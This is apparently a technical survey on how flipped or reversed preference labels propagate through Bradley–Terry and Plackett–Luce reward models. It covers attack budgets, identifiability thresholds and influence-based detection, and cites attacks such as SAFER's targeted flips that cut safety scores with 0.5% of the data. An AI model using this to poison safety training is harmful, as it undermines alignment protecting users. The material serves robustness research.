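False votes affect untouched pairs here too. If voters have compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C, a flipped vote between A and B moves the A–B and A–C gaps by 1/w each and leaves the B–C gap unchanged. If voters also compare A with C, and all three edges have weight w, the A–B gap moves by only 2/(3w), and the A–C and B–C gaps each move by 1/(3w). The same equations describe voltages in an electrical network whose wires have conductances w, so extra routes between two items reduce the effect of a false vote between them.

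When every response has its own score, a false label can change scores only on its own prompt, because the Laplacian and its inverse both split into one block per connected group. A penalty only adds λ to the diagonal, so the blocks stay separate.

With shared features, every comparison adds its zzᵀ to the same d-by-d matrix, whatever its prompt, so there are no such blocks. A flip on one prompt affects a pair on another whenever vᵀH⁻¹z is nonzero, even if no comparison connects them.

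*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applies the one-hot version to leaderboards. The method treats each vote's weight as continuous and uses this approximation to find the most influential votes. It then drops those votes and refits the ranking to see whether the top places change. Refitting a leaderboard takes little compute, so the approximation is easy to check directly, whereas the same check for a reward model requires a new training run.

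### Lopsided preferences

A comparison that nearly always has the same winner has a weight p(1 − p) close to zero, so it does little to hold its score gap in place. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work out what this means for pairs that nobody compared. Suppose the data compare i with k and k with j. The Bradley–Terry prediction for i against j is

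pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + (1 − pᵢₖ)(1 − pₖⱼ) / (pᵢₖpₖⱼ)),

and its rate of change with respect to pᵢₖ is

pₖⱼ(1 − pₖⱼ) / (pᵢₖ + pₖⱼ − 2pᵢₖpₖⱼ − 1)².

This rate is largest when one of the two known probabilities is close to 1 and the other close to 0. With pᵢₖ = 0.99 and pₖⱼ = 0.02 it is about 22. In an example by Xu and Kankanhalli, two models trained on these preferences learn slightly different values for pᵢₖ, 0.9999 and 0.9801. Their predictions for i against j are then about 0.995 and 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first, but its formula gives 0.995.)

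One flipped vote can cause a jump like this (own calculation). If i beat k in 99 of 100 votes, a single flip reduces that to 98. With pₖⱼ still at 0.02, the prediction for i against j falls from 67% to 50%, because the score gap between i and k shrinks by 0.70. If i and k had been tied at 50 votes each, the flip would have moved the gap by only 0.04.

Xu and Kankanhalli find that the Plackett–Luce model is similarly sensitive, but over a smaller range of probabilities. They measure the region where the output changes more than M times as fast as the input. For M = 2, their formulas imply that this region covers about 7.4% of all combinations of the two input probabilities for Bradley–Terry, and at most 4.2% for rankings of three or more items (own calculation). They conclude that longer rankings may make preference models more robust.

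That conclusion doesn't settle whether k-way labels limit the spread of corruption, because the two areas describe different outputs. The Plackett–Luce figure concerns the probability of one complete ranking. The probabilities of all possible rankings sum to one, so each is usually small and has less room to change. For a single pair, the two models give the same probability, so a given change in the scores affects both equally.

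Xu and Kankanhalli also tested a language model, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of samples. The share of samples in which the second beat the third varied across datasets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and no sample compared the first with the third. The trained model's preference on that missing pair swung from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data. Some swings happened outside the predicted regions, and Xu and Kankanhalli suspect the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimisation are the cause. Because the second animal was compared with both of the others, fitting a separate score to each animal would also have let the changes affect the missing pair to some extent.

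### From features to gradients

A neural network's features change as it trains, so it has no fixed z. But near a given set of parameters, the score is approximately linear in them, so the gradient of the score, ∇r(x, y), can take the place of φ. This gradient measures how much the score would change with a small change in each parameter. The feature difference becomes the winner's gradient minus the loser's. Two comparisons affect each other when the inner product of their gradient differences, called a kernel, is nonzero.

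Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, write this out for DPO. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, a common shortcut for large models. For one training pair and one held-out pair, their formula reduces to

β²(1 − p)(1 − p′) (g_w − g_l)·(g′_w − g′_l),

where g is the gradient of a response's log-probability and the primes mark the held-out pair. A positive value means that training on the first pair should improve the prediction for the second. The factor 1 − p is the strength of the push from an honest label, and a flipped label replaces it with −p.

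Yang and colleagues show that the flip identity stays exact for any differentiable network, so flipping a comparison still changes the gradient of the loss by the winner's gradient minus the loser's. But that difference now depends on the current parameters, and several conclusions from the linear case no longer follow. An attacker can make the gradient vanish at a target, but training may converge elsewhere because the loss can have many such points. A small remaining gradient no longer guarantees that the trained parameters are close to the target. In the two-stage recipe, training the language model can also amplify or dampen a change in the reward model.

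The approximation also treats overlaps as fixed, although two pairs that have little in common at the start of training may share a feature that the network learns later. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by differentiating through the training run. Their metagradient measures how a small change in one comparison's weight would affect the loss on a separate target set after many training steps. They use it to choose a weight for each comparison, hoping the weights will carry over to new prompts.

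In one test, Driss and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model on about 155,000 human votes from Arena and evaluated it on held-out science, mathematics and coding pairs. Learned weights on the comparisons reduced the loss to 0.578. TRAK, the best of three methods that estimate each comparison's contribution with less computation and keep only the highest-scoring comparisons, reached 0.619. Reweighting is more flexible than selection, so part of that difference may not come from better estimates. Their method did significantly worse when they differentiated through only a few steps at a time, which is more direct evidence that the training path matters.

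Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix also has a drawback. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, compared the two versions on a reward model with one billion parameters and about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the comparisons that the version without the Hessian rated most harmful worked about as well as removing comparisons at random. Removing those chosen by the full version raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. The simpler version was better at finding the most helpful comparisons. Removing its top 30% cut accuracy to chance, whereas removing the full version's top 30% left accuracy at about 56%.

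### Evidence from held-out prompts

The clearest way to test whether corrupted labels affect scores on other prompts is to flip labels, retrain the model and score it on those prompts. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAFER* with reward models of one and three billion parameters. They trained the models on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark that scores safety and ordinary chat separately.

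Shi and colleagues chose which labels to flip with a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites the reward model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which here had 16,384. Many such features have a meaning people can recognise, such as refusing a harmful request. They looked for features that were much more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. They then flipped the pairs in which these features most strongly favoured the chosen response. For comparison, they also flipped random pairs, and pairs selected by the difference in reward between the two responses.

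The smaller model gave these results, with the safety score before the chat score:

| Pairs flipped | Random choice | Choice by reward | Choice by safety features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 / 89.4 | 92.3 / 89.4 | 92.3 / 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 / 91.9 | 89.9 / 88.8 | 83.1 / 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 / 89.9 | 86.1 / 79.6 | 79.7 / 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 / 88.3 | 82.0 / 63.7 | 78.1 / 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 / 84.1 | 77.7 / 57.5 | 71.8 / 91.3 |

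About 510 well-chosen flips, 0.5% of the data, lowered the safety score by nine points, while ten times as many random flips left it unchanged. The larger model followed the same pattern. Its safety score fell from 94.9 to 86.9 with 0.5% of the data flipped and to 75.1 with 5% flipped.

Random flips do little because they weaken preferences without overturning them. Flipping 5% of comparisons at random turns a 90% preference into an 86% preference (own calculation). But when flips share a direction in feature space, their effects add up.

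All the flipped pairs came from safety datasets, but flipping 5% of them, selected by reward, lowered the chat score to 57.5, not far above the 50 expected from guessing. Selecting pairs by safety features left the chat score almost unchanged. The formula for linear rewards predicts this kind of difference, since a flip affects only pairs whose features overlap with those of the flipped pair. Shi and colleagues did not measure gradients or curvature, so their results support the mechanism but do not test the predicted size of the changes. Small differences in the table also mean little, since flipping 0.5% of labels at random appeared to raise the chat score by 2.5 points. Access to a reward model already trained on the clean data also put their attacker in a strong position.

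Driss and colleagues found that false votes can affect scores on other prompts even when nobody selected the votes for maximum effect. They mixed human votes with up to 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversaries. This could raise the loss on held-out expert prompts, especially when there were few human votes for each flagged one. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases.

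Even honest labels can shift scores on other prompts in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated the influence of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on a separate validation set, divided the pairs into thirds by estimated influence, and continued training two small language models on each third. After training on the lowest third, the models on average gave the rejected responses in 300 test pairs a higher implicit reward than the chosen ones. The highest third led to overfitting, with larger average margins but eventually a rising loss. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement. Very high estimated influence is therefore a poor guide to whether a pair will help in general, perhaps because the validation set is an imperfect sample of people's preferences.

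Influence estimates can also help trace damage back to its source. Min and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. They then estimated which training pairs increased the loss on a validation set whose preferred answers were short and helpful. The estimates ranked a flipped pair as more harmful than an unflipped one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When 4.17% of the labels were flipped to favour flattering responses, the figure was 71%. It fell to 62% with validation pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, so the estimates are less informative when the validation prompts differ from the training prompts.

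The same method found errors in the original labels. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful-looking pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

A ranking of suspect training examples can be useful even if the predicted size of each effect is wrong, as it often is in large language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of reweighting or removing the data. It also describes Infusion, an attack that uses influence functions to decide how to alter training examples. Infusion reliably changed behaviour only in vision models, and its effect on language models faded with longer training.

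The effect of a corrupted pair is even harder to predict if the attacker doesn't know which model the developers will train. Zhang and colleagues found that a pair that helps one model can harm another. But Driss and colleagues found that pair weights learned on a model with 0.5 billion parameters also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Both findings can hold because weights can help on average across tens of thousands of pairs even if many individual pairs behave differently in the larger model. An attack that relies on hundreds of flips in a common direction is therefore more likely to carry over to another model than one that relies on a few carefully chosen pairs.

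## How many comparisons does one corrupted k-way ranking corrupt?

One corrupted ranking of k responses can reverse between one and all k(k − 1)/2 of its pairwise comparisons, or up to 6 for k = 4 and 36 for k = 9. The effect on a reward model is smaller than those counts suggest because the comparisons share responses. Uncorrupted rankings also produce many comparisons each, so a corrupted one has a disproportionate effect mainly when it ranks more responses than the others do or when the rest of the data consists of single pairs.

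### Counting the flipped pairs

Rank breaking turns the ranking a, b, c, d into six records: a beats b, a beats c, a beats d, b beats c, b beats d and c beats d. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, call this full breaking and credit Azari Soufiani and colleagues with introducing the technique in 2013. If someone replaces an honest ranking with a false one, every pair that the two rankings put in opposite orders becomes a label flip. The number of flips depends on how the attacker rearranges the list:

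| False ranking | Flipped pairs | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last response moved to the top | k − 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Random order (average) | k(k − 1)/4 | 3 | 18 |
| Top and bottom halves exchanged | k²/4, rounded down | 4 | 20 |
| Whole order reversed | k(k − 1)/2 | 6 | 36 |

These counts assume that developers train on every implied pair, and many don't. Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce ratings or rankings to one chosen and one rejected response. If developers keep only the best and worst of four responses, a full reversal corrupts one pair and a swap of the middle two corrupts none.

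*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. The researchers left out pairs that follow from other pairs by transitivity, because including them had caused severe overfitting, with accuracy near 90% on training data but below 60% on test data. Omitting them also limits the damage from some attacks (own calculation). If developers keep only pairs of neighbours in the ranking and an attacker moves d to the top of a, b, c, d, the records become d beats a, a beats b and b beats c. Only one of the three is false, compared with three of six under full breaking, which keeps every pair. Reversing the ranking still makes every record false.

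### Pairs, rankings or people

If all rankings have the same length, corrupting 1% of them corrupts at most 1% of the pairs. The share of pairs can be much larger if the false rankings are longer than the honest ones. If an attacker reverses a share ε of the rankings, each false ranking contributes m′ pairs and each honest one m, the corrupted share of pairs is

εm′ / [εm′ + (1 − ε)m].

If the corrupted 1% of rankings have nine responses each and the rest have four, the corrupted rankings account for 0.36/6.30, or 5.7%, of the pairwise comparisons. If the lengths are reversed, they account for only 0.17%. Rankings in InstructGPT's data ranged from four to nine responses.

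A small share of false pairs can also be spread over a large share of the rankings. An attacker who swaps two adjacent items in every ranking corrupts only 17% of the pairs for k = 4 and 2.8% for k = 9, but a defence that discards every ranking containing a false pair would discard the whole dataset.

An attack budget should count what the attacker controls. Pairs are the right unit if the attacker edits the stored comparisons after rank breaking, because they can then flip one pair at a time. An attacker who submits a ranking decides all its pairs at once, so a guarantee stated in pairs has to be converted to rankings. A guarantee against any 600 flipped pairs covers 100 reversed rankings of four responses, but only 16 reversed rankings of nine responses.

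If the threat is a dishonest annotator, the relevant quantity is the share of the data that person supplies. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had divided the 33,000 prompts equally, each would have ranked responses to about 825. A contractor who reversed every ranking would have corrupted about 5,000 pairs if each list had four responses, or about 30,000 if each had nine. Either way, that is about 2.5% of all pairs, provided that everyone's lists are the same length.

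Removing a suspected annotator's data may reduce a reward model's accuracy only slightly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on.

### The push from a false ranking

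For a linear reward, flipping one pair shifts the gradient of the loss by the pair's feature difference. Adding up the flips from a false ranking gives a simple formula (own derivation). If x is a response's feature vector, the total shift is the sum over the ranked responses of

(new position − old position) · x.

In a full reversal, the multipliers run k − 1, k − 3, …, −(k − 1) from the best response to the worst. For k = 4 they are 3, 1, −1 and −3. The shift is a single vector that doesn't depend on the model's current parameters.

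To compare sizes, suppose every feature vector has length 1. Flipping one pair then shifts the gradient by at most 2, which happens when the two responses have opposite features. The largest shift from a false ranking is the sum of the multipliers without their signs:

| False ranking | Largest shift, k = 4 | Largest shift, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours swapped | 2 | 2 |
| Last response moved to the top | 6 | 16 |
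| Top and bottom halves exchanged | 8 | 40 |
| Whole order reversed | 8 | 40 |

A reversal can therefore produce a shift 4 times as large as one flipped pair can for k = 4, although it flips 6 pairs, and 20 times as large for k = 9, although it flips 36. The flips can't all have their full effect in the same direction, because two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. If a and b were 2 apart, and b and c were 2 apart in the same direction, a and c would be 4 apart. With four responses, the shift is largest when a and b have the same features and c and d have the opposite ones. Four of the six pairs then contribute 2 each, while a–b and c–d contribute nothing. Exchanging the top and bottom halves therefore produces an equally large shift with fewer flips.

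Moving one response to the top can have an effect of 2 per flipped pair, the maximum for any flip. An attacker who wants to promote one kind of response therefore loses nothing by corrupting rankings instead of individual pairs.

When the responses have perpendicular features, such as one-hot features, reversing a ranking shifts the gradient by √20, or about 4.5, for k = 4 and by about 15.5 for k = 9. Flipping one pair shifts it by about 1.4, and flipping six pairs on separate prompts would shift it by about 3.5, less than the k = 4 reversal. If the features were perfectly aligned, six flips would shift the gradient by 12, compared with at most 8 for the k = 4 reversal. An attacker who knows the features can therefore do more with six well-chosen pairs on different prompts than with one ranking of four responses.

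### Dividing by the number of pairs

InstructGPT's loss divides by the number of pairs in a ranking, k(k − 1)/2. Lambert explains that, without this division, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total loss because they generate more pairs. After the division, a reversal shifts the gradient by at most 8/6 = 1.33 for k = 4 and 40/36 = 1.11 for k = 9, compared with at most 2 for a flip in a dataset of single pairs.

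The division also shrinks the gradients from honest rankings, so it doesn't make a dataset of rankings safer. If every ranking has the same length, the division only multiplies the whole loss by a constant. That leaves the best-fitting reward unchanged unless training adds a separate penalty on large weights, which becomes relatively stronger.

In a small example where all lists have the same length (own calculation), responses a and b have some feature and c and d lack it. Annotators put a and b above c and d in 80 of 100 rankings, and below them in the other 20. Each ranking yields four pairs that differ in the feature, so the count is 320 to 80 and the fitted weight is log 4, or 1.39. If an attacker reverses ten of the 80 rankings, the count becomes 280 to 120 and the weight falls to 0.85. A dataset of 100 single pairs, split 80 to 20, would also give a weight of 1.39, falling to 0.85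 if ten of the 80 were flipped, because every ranking, honest or false, adds the same number of pairs.

The division does matter when rankings vary in length, because it gives every ranking the same total weight. In the earlier example, where 1% of rankings produced 5.7% of the pairs, it reduces the false pairs' share of the total weight to 1%. With this kind of loss, a poisoning budget is naturally measured in rankings.

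InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in a single pass when all the pairs were shuffled into one dataset, because each response could take part in k − 1 separate updates. All the pairs from a prompt were therefore processed together. With shuffled pairs, a model would have up to eight chances to memorise each misplaced response in a false ranking of nine. Keeping the pairs together probably makes false rankings harder to memorise, as it does with honest ones.

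*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, follows a similar approach. Its training method puts all the responses to a prompt into one batch if they fit, and moves any surplus to later batches. Some comparisons may then never enter the loss, including some that a false ranking has flipped.

### Fitting the ranking as a whole

Developers can also fit the Plackett–Luce model to the whole ranking without breaking it into pairs. For k above 2, the shift a false ranking causes then depends on the model's current scores.

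For four responses with equal scores, reversing the ranking gives weights of 1.83, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.83, whereas full breaking gives 3, 1, −1 and −3 (own calculation). At each stage, the loss pushes down every remaining response in proportion to its chance of being picked. When the top response is ranked first, it goes through only the first stage, where its chance is ¼. When it is ranked last, it goes through all four stages, for a total of ¼ + ⅓ + ½ + 1 = 2.08. Its weight is the difference, 2.08 − 0.25 = 1.83.

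If the model is already almost certain of the honest order, the weights approach 3, −1, −1 and −1, so the false ranking mainly pushes down the best response. Yang and colleagues' search for flips that reach a chosen target relies on each flip having the same effect whatever the parameters are, so an attacker can't use it unchanged against the Plackett–Luce loss.

With equal scores and features of length 1, the largest gradient shift under Plackett–Luce is 4.7 for k = 4 and 11.4 for k = 9, compared with 8 and 40 under full breaking. But the Plackett–Luce loss also curves less, so a gradient shift of a given size moves the scores further. If many honest annotators rank the same equally good responses, and each response has its own score, one reversed ranking moves the fitted scores only about 6% less under Plackett–Luce than under full breaking for k = 4, and about 12% less for k = 9 (own calculation).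 Most of the apparent protection therefore comes from the smaller scale of the Plackett–Luce loss.

### Dependence among the implied pairs

Full breaking treats the pairs from one ranking as independent votes, but they are dependent because a ranking can't contain a cycle. If three responses are equally good, a given response beats both others in a third of rankings, but would do so only a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent. Four responses give six pairs, which could come out in 64 ways if they were independent, but a ranking allows only 24.

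Even so, full breaking can recover the true scores. Han and Xu prove this for rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model, as long as the scores and list lengths stay bounded and the comparisons link the items well enough. The fitted scores make each item's expected position match its average observed position. An item's expected position depends only on its chance of losing to each other item, and the broken pairs estimate those chances correctly.

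The dependence affects how precise the estimates are, but the rankings are independent of each other, so the errors still average out as more rankings arrive. In Han and Xu's simulations, full breaking had only a slightly larger standard deviation than the full Plackett–Luce fit. It also took much less computation to calculate uncertainty, since the number of operations per ranking grows roughly as k² instead of k!.

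Han and Xu's theorem doesn't cover typical reward-model data, where responses to different prompts are never compared. Zhu and colleagues fill this gap for linear rewards. They prove that the Plackett–Luce fit and full breaking both converge on the true parameters in the directions that the comparisons cover, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rankings. With enough data, the Plackett–Luce fit is more precise. Their error bound for a limited number of rankings favours full breaking for longer lists, but they attribute this to a loose proof. They also assume short lists, citing advice that people should compare no more than seven options, whereas InstructGPT's lists had up to nine.

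All of these results assume honest rankings. False rankings concentrate errors in far fewer prompts than random noise does. Suppose 33,000 prompts have four responses each. If every pair independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 1,900 prompts will contain at least one false pair, and almost certainly none will contain four or more. If an attacker instead reverses 1% of the rankings, the expected share of false pairs is the same, but 330 prompts have all six pairs wrong and the rest have none (own calculation). A guarantee against independent label noise at a rate of 1% does not cover this second dataset.

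### When honest rankings mislead

The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on the other responses in the list. When this assumption fails, longer lists can produce a bad reward model without any attack. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) demonstrates this with simulated annotators, most of whom preferred GPT-4's responses. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of tests. When each training query had four responses, accuracy fell below 50% and the model tended to give GPT-3.5's responses higher scores.

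Near-duplicates can cause this kind of reversal (own example). Suppose 60% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones, and a list has three equally good detailed answers and one short one. If annotators name only their favourite, the short answer gets 40% of the votes and each detailed one gets 20%. The fitted model then predicts that the short answer beats a detailed one two times in three. A Plackett–Luce model fitted to full rankings predicts that a detailed answer beats the short one 71% of the time, which is the right direction but too high. Full breaking gives the correct 60%.

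So full breaking can be more reliable than the theoretically more efficient method when the model's assumptions fail. The example also means that reversed preferences in a reward model are not, by themselves, evidence of poisoning.

### What a longer ranking is worth

In theory, longer rankings can reduce the number of questions annotators have to answer. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, study a learner that searches for the best item by choosing small sets of items to test. Seeing the ranking of the top m items in each set, instead of just the winner, reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of m.

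Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use another property of the Plackett–Luce model, that pairs with no response in common are independent. A list of four therefore contains two independent comparisons, and a list of nine contains four. But they warn that the resulting savings "might be an artifact of the PL model". If a list contained several copies of A and of B, a real person would be unlikely to judge each A–B pair afresh. Mistakes may not be independent either, since an annotator who misunderstands one response may misjudge similar ones in the same list.

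Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared the approaches on a simulated robot arm. They had the model GPT-5.6 Luna rank pictures of the arm by how close it was to finishing a task. They trained some reward models on lists of three, four or five pictures, using either the Plackett–Luce loss or full breaking, and others on single pairs. They then used the reward models to train the robot.

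No method was clearly best across three tasks, with five training runs per method. The two ways of using lists differed most in a button-pressing task with five pictures, where robots succeeded 26% of the time with Plackett–Luce and 7% with full breaking. Correcting for multiple statistical tests raised the p-value from 0.045 to 0.405, so the gap could easily be chance. Single pairs did about as well as lists, even though each round used the same number of pairs or rankings.

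Katkuri and colleagues planted no false labels, so their experiment doesn't show whether lists or pairs withstand corruption better. A direct test would need to corrupt the same share of rankings and of single pairs, use lists of equal length, and measure accuracy on clean prompts. It would also need to include both reversals and scattered flips, because they distribute the same number of false pairs very differently.

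Longer lists don't necessarily lead to more honest mistakes. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts trained simulated robots with two interfaces, one for comparing pairs and one for exploring and comparing groups. All but one expert gave more preferences with the group interface, and the overall error rate was lower, though the experts found the pairwise interface easier to use.

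### k-way labels in current use

Pairs are still the usual format for preference data. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), datasets may contain longer rankings, but pairs remain common because they are simple and fit standard models of choice. Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Lambert describes, uses about a million preference pairs. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's public arena for language models, which builds its leaderboard from pairwise preferences with a Bradley–Terry model.

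Some datasets, such as UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, have more than two responses per prompt. The dataset in *Cheems* does too, but its annotations give only a partial order, so one false judgment can corrupt fewer pairs than in a full ranking. Lambert names the early Starling models (7 and 34 billion parameters) as examples of models trained with a Plackett–Luce loss.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically include a prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one. If six mislabeled records came from one ranking and nothing links them, an auditor can't tell whether one annotator made a mistake or six did.

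## What takes the place of the comparison graph when rewards depend on features?

For a linear reward, the covariance matrix of the feature differences has the same role as the comparison graph for a list of scores. The graph's weak points, its sparse cuts, correspond to directions in feature space that few comparisons inform, such as a feature that rarely differs between two responses to the same prompt. With exact preference probabilities, an attacker can make the true reward impossible to identify by corrupting half of the comparisons that inform a single direction. Depending on the features, that can be nearly half of the dataset or a tiny fraction.

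### From edges to directions

Under one-hot features, an edge between items i and j has the feature difference eᵢ − eⱼ. With other features, a comparison can contribute any vector z with d entries, and a graph no longer describes the data. The covariance matrix does:

S = (1/N) · (the sum of zzᵀ over all N comparisons).

Zhu and colleagues point out that with one-hot features, S is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. Unlike the Hessian, which is used to predict the effect of a flip, S has no weights that depend on the fitted probabilities. Flipping a label only reverses the sign of z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged. Developers can therefore compute S without trusting any labels, and an attacker has to add or remove comparisons to change S.

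A direction is any nonzero vector v in feature space, and vᵀSv is the average of (z·v)² over the comparisons. Suppose v is 1 for one group of items and 0 for the rest. Then z·v is 1 or −1 for every edge between the groups and 0 for every other edge, so vᵀSv is the share of edges that cross the cut. The other graph terms translate in the same way:

| List of scores | Linear reward |
|---|---|
| Edge between two items | Feature difference z |
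| Laplacian | Covariance matrix S |
| Cut | Direction v |
| Edge that crosses the cut | Comparison with z·v ≠ 0 |
| Sparse cut | Direction that few comparisons inform |
| Connected graph | Feature differences that span the feature space |
| Constant added to every score | Direction that no comparison informs |

When rewards depend on shared features, a ranking for one prompt can help determine rewards for another, even if the comparison graph doesn't connect them. With three features, a ranking of four responses to one prompt can determine all three weights, and therefore the scores of responses to every other prompt. A ranking of k responses supplies at most k − 1 independent feature differences, because the rest are sums of those. A model with 4,096 features therefore needs at least 1,366 rankings of four responses before the data can inform every direction in feature space (own calculation).

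A feature can be common in the data even if the comparisons provide no information about its weight. For example, if every response to a coding prompt contains code, comparing those responses doesn't help estimate the weight on containing code.

### A majority in every direction

Suppose each clean comparison is labeled with the exact probability that an honest annotator prefers the first response, as it would be after unlimited votes, and the attacker can set the other labels to anything. Then the true θ is identifiable if and only if, for every direction v, clean comparisons outnumber corrupted ones among the comparisons with z·v ≠ 0 (own derivation).

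This is enough because the true θ fits more labels than any other parameter vector θ′. With v = θ′ − θ, the two make the same prediction for a comparison exactly when z·v = 0. Where their predictions differ, θ fits every clean label, so θ′ can fit only corrupted ones, which are in the minority there.

The condition is also necessary. If corrupted comparisons are at least as numerous as clean ones in some direction v, the attacker can set their labels to the predictions of θ + v. Then θ + v explains the data with no more corruption than θ does, and no method can determine which of the two is correct.

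With one-hot features, requiring a clean majority in every direction is equivalent to the cut majority condition of Agarwal and colleagues. Each cut is a direction, so a majority in every direction includes a majority across every cut. Conversely, any direction groups the items into classes that share a value, and the informative edges are those between classes. Adding up the cuts that separate each class from the rest counts every such edge exactly twice, so a clean majority across all those cuts gives a clean majority in the direction.

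The log-odds of a clean label equal θ·z, so taking the log-odds of every label turns the problem into linear regression with outliers. The condition agrees with known results for that problem. *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can corrupt any B measurements. Its theorem implies that exact recovery is always possible only if each direction has more than 2B informative measurements, so that most of them stay clean whichever B the attacker corrupts.

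Classical robust statistics contains a similar count. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of the data that must be corrupted to push its answer arbitrarily far off. *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* (2022) gives a maximum breakdown point of ⌊(N − κ + 1)/2⌋/N for the estimators it studies, where κ is the largest number of the N data points on one hyperplane. If κ counts the comparisons that are uninformative about the worst direction, this is the share at which corrupted comparisons become as numerous as the clean ones that are informative about it.

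### Between half of the data and almost none

With N comparisons and d features, the feature differences are in general position if any d of them are linearly independent, as we would expect of random vectors. A direction can then be perpendicular to at most d − 1 of them, so at least N − d + 1 comparisons give information about it. The true reward stays identifiable as long as fewer than half of those are corrupt. For 100,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, about 48% of the whole dataset can be corrupt.

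The threshold for random graphs was a quarter, but that figure assumes an attacker who must stay within the same share of every item's edges. The contrast is much larger if the attacker can choose comparisons freely. These examples all have 4,950 comparisons and 99 free parameters (own calculation):

| Feature differences | Corrupted comparisons that can hide the truth | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
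| All pairs among 100 items, one-hot features | 50 | 1% |
| General position | 2,426 | 49% |
| One feature differs in only 20 comparisons | 10 | 0.2% |

One-hot differences are far from general position because each has only two nonzero entries, so few comparisons carry information about any particular item. When feature differences are in general position, nearly every comparison carries some information about every direction, and honest comparisons from the entire dataset can outweigh the false ones.

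The last row shows how sharing features can fail to help. A direction's local poison rate is the corrupted share of the comparisons that inform that direction. The majority condition requires this rate to stay below one half in every direction. If a feature differs in 40 of 100,000 comparisons and an attacker corrupts 20 of those 40, the overall poison rate is 0.02% and the local poison rate is 50%. If no honest comparison involves the feature, one injected comparison can determine its weight.

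The same argument applies with k-way rankings in place of pairs, provided each list comes with exact Plackett–Luce probabilities (own derivation). A ranking gives information about direction v unless v gives all k responses the same value. For 33,000 prompts and 4,096 features in general position, the reward stays identifiable until about 43.8% of the labels are corrupt with single pairs, and about 47.9% with rankings of four. The threshold is higher for rankings because at most 1,365 lists can be uninformative about any one direction, compared with 4,095 pairs.

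For a rare feature, however, rank breaking can multiply the damage. If only one of the nine responses in a false ranking has the feature, that ranking adds eight comparisons about it. Three such rankings add 24 comparisons, more than 20 honest single pairs would.

### Counting comparisons or weighing them

The count treats a comparison with z·v = 0.0001 the same as one with z·v = 1. This makes no difference when the probabilities are known exactly, because any deviation reveals a false label, but it matters a great deal with real votes. An evenly matched pair with z·v = 0.0001 would need about 400 million votes to reduce the sampling error to the size of the effect of changing the weight by one (own calculation). A language model's features are rarely exactly equal for two responses, so its data could satisfy the count almost everywhere and still provide very little information about some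 directions.

A practical method must also run in reasonable time. *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression* (Karmalkar and Price, 2018) analyses L1 regression, a simple method that minimises the sum of absolute errors. The proof compares magnitudes instead of counts. The method recovers the truth if, in every direction v, the total of |z·v| over clean comparisons exceeds the total over corrupted ones.

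For features drawn from a normal distribution, the method tolerates corruption of up to about 23.9% of the responses, while 50% is possible in principle. The limit is lower because the attacker can pick the comparisons with the largest |z·v|, and the top 23.9% account for half of the total |z·v|. Karmalkar and Price show that this limit is exact for the method. They also note that the classical estimators with a 50% breakdown point take time exponential in the number of features, so they are impractical for thousands of features.

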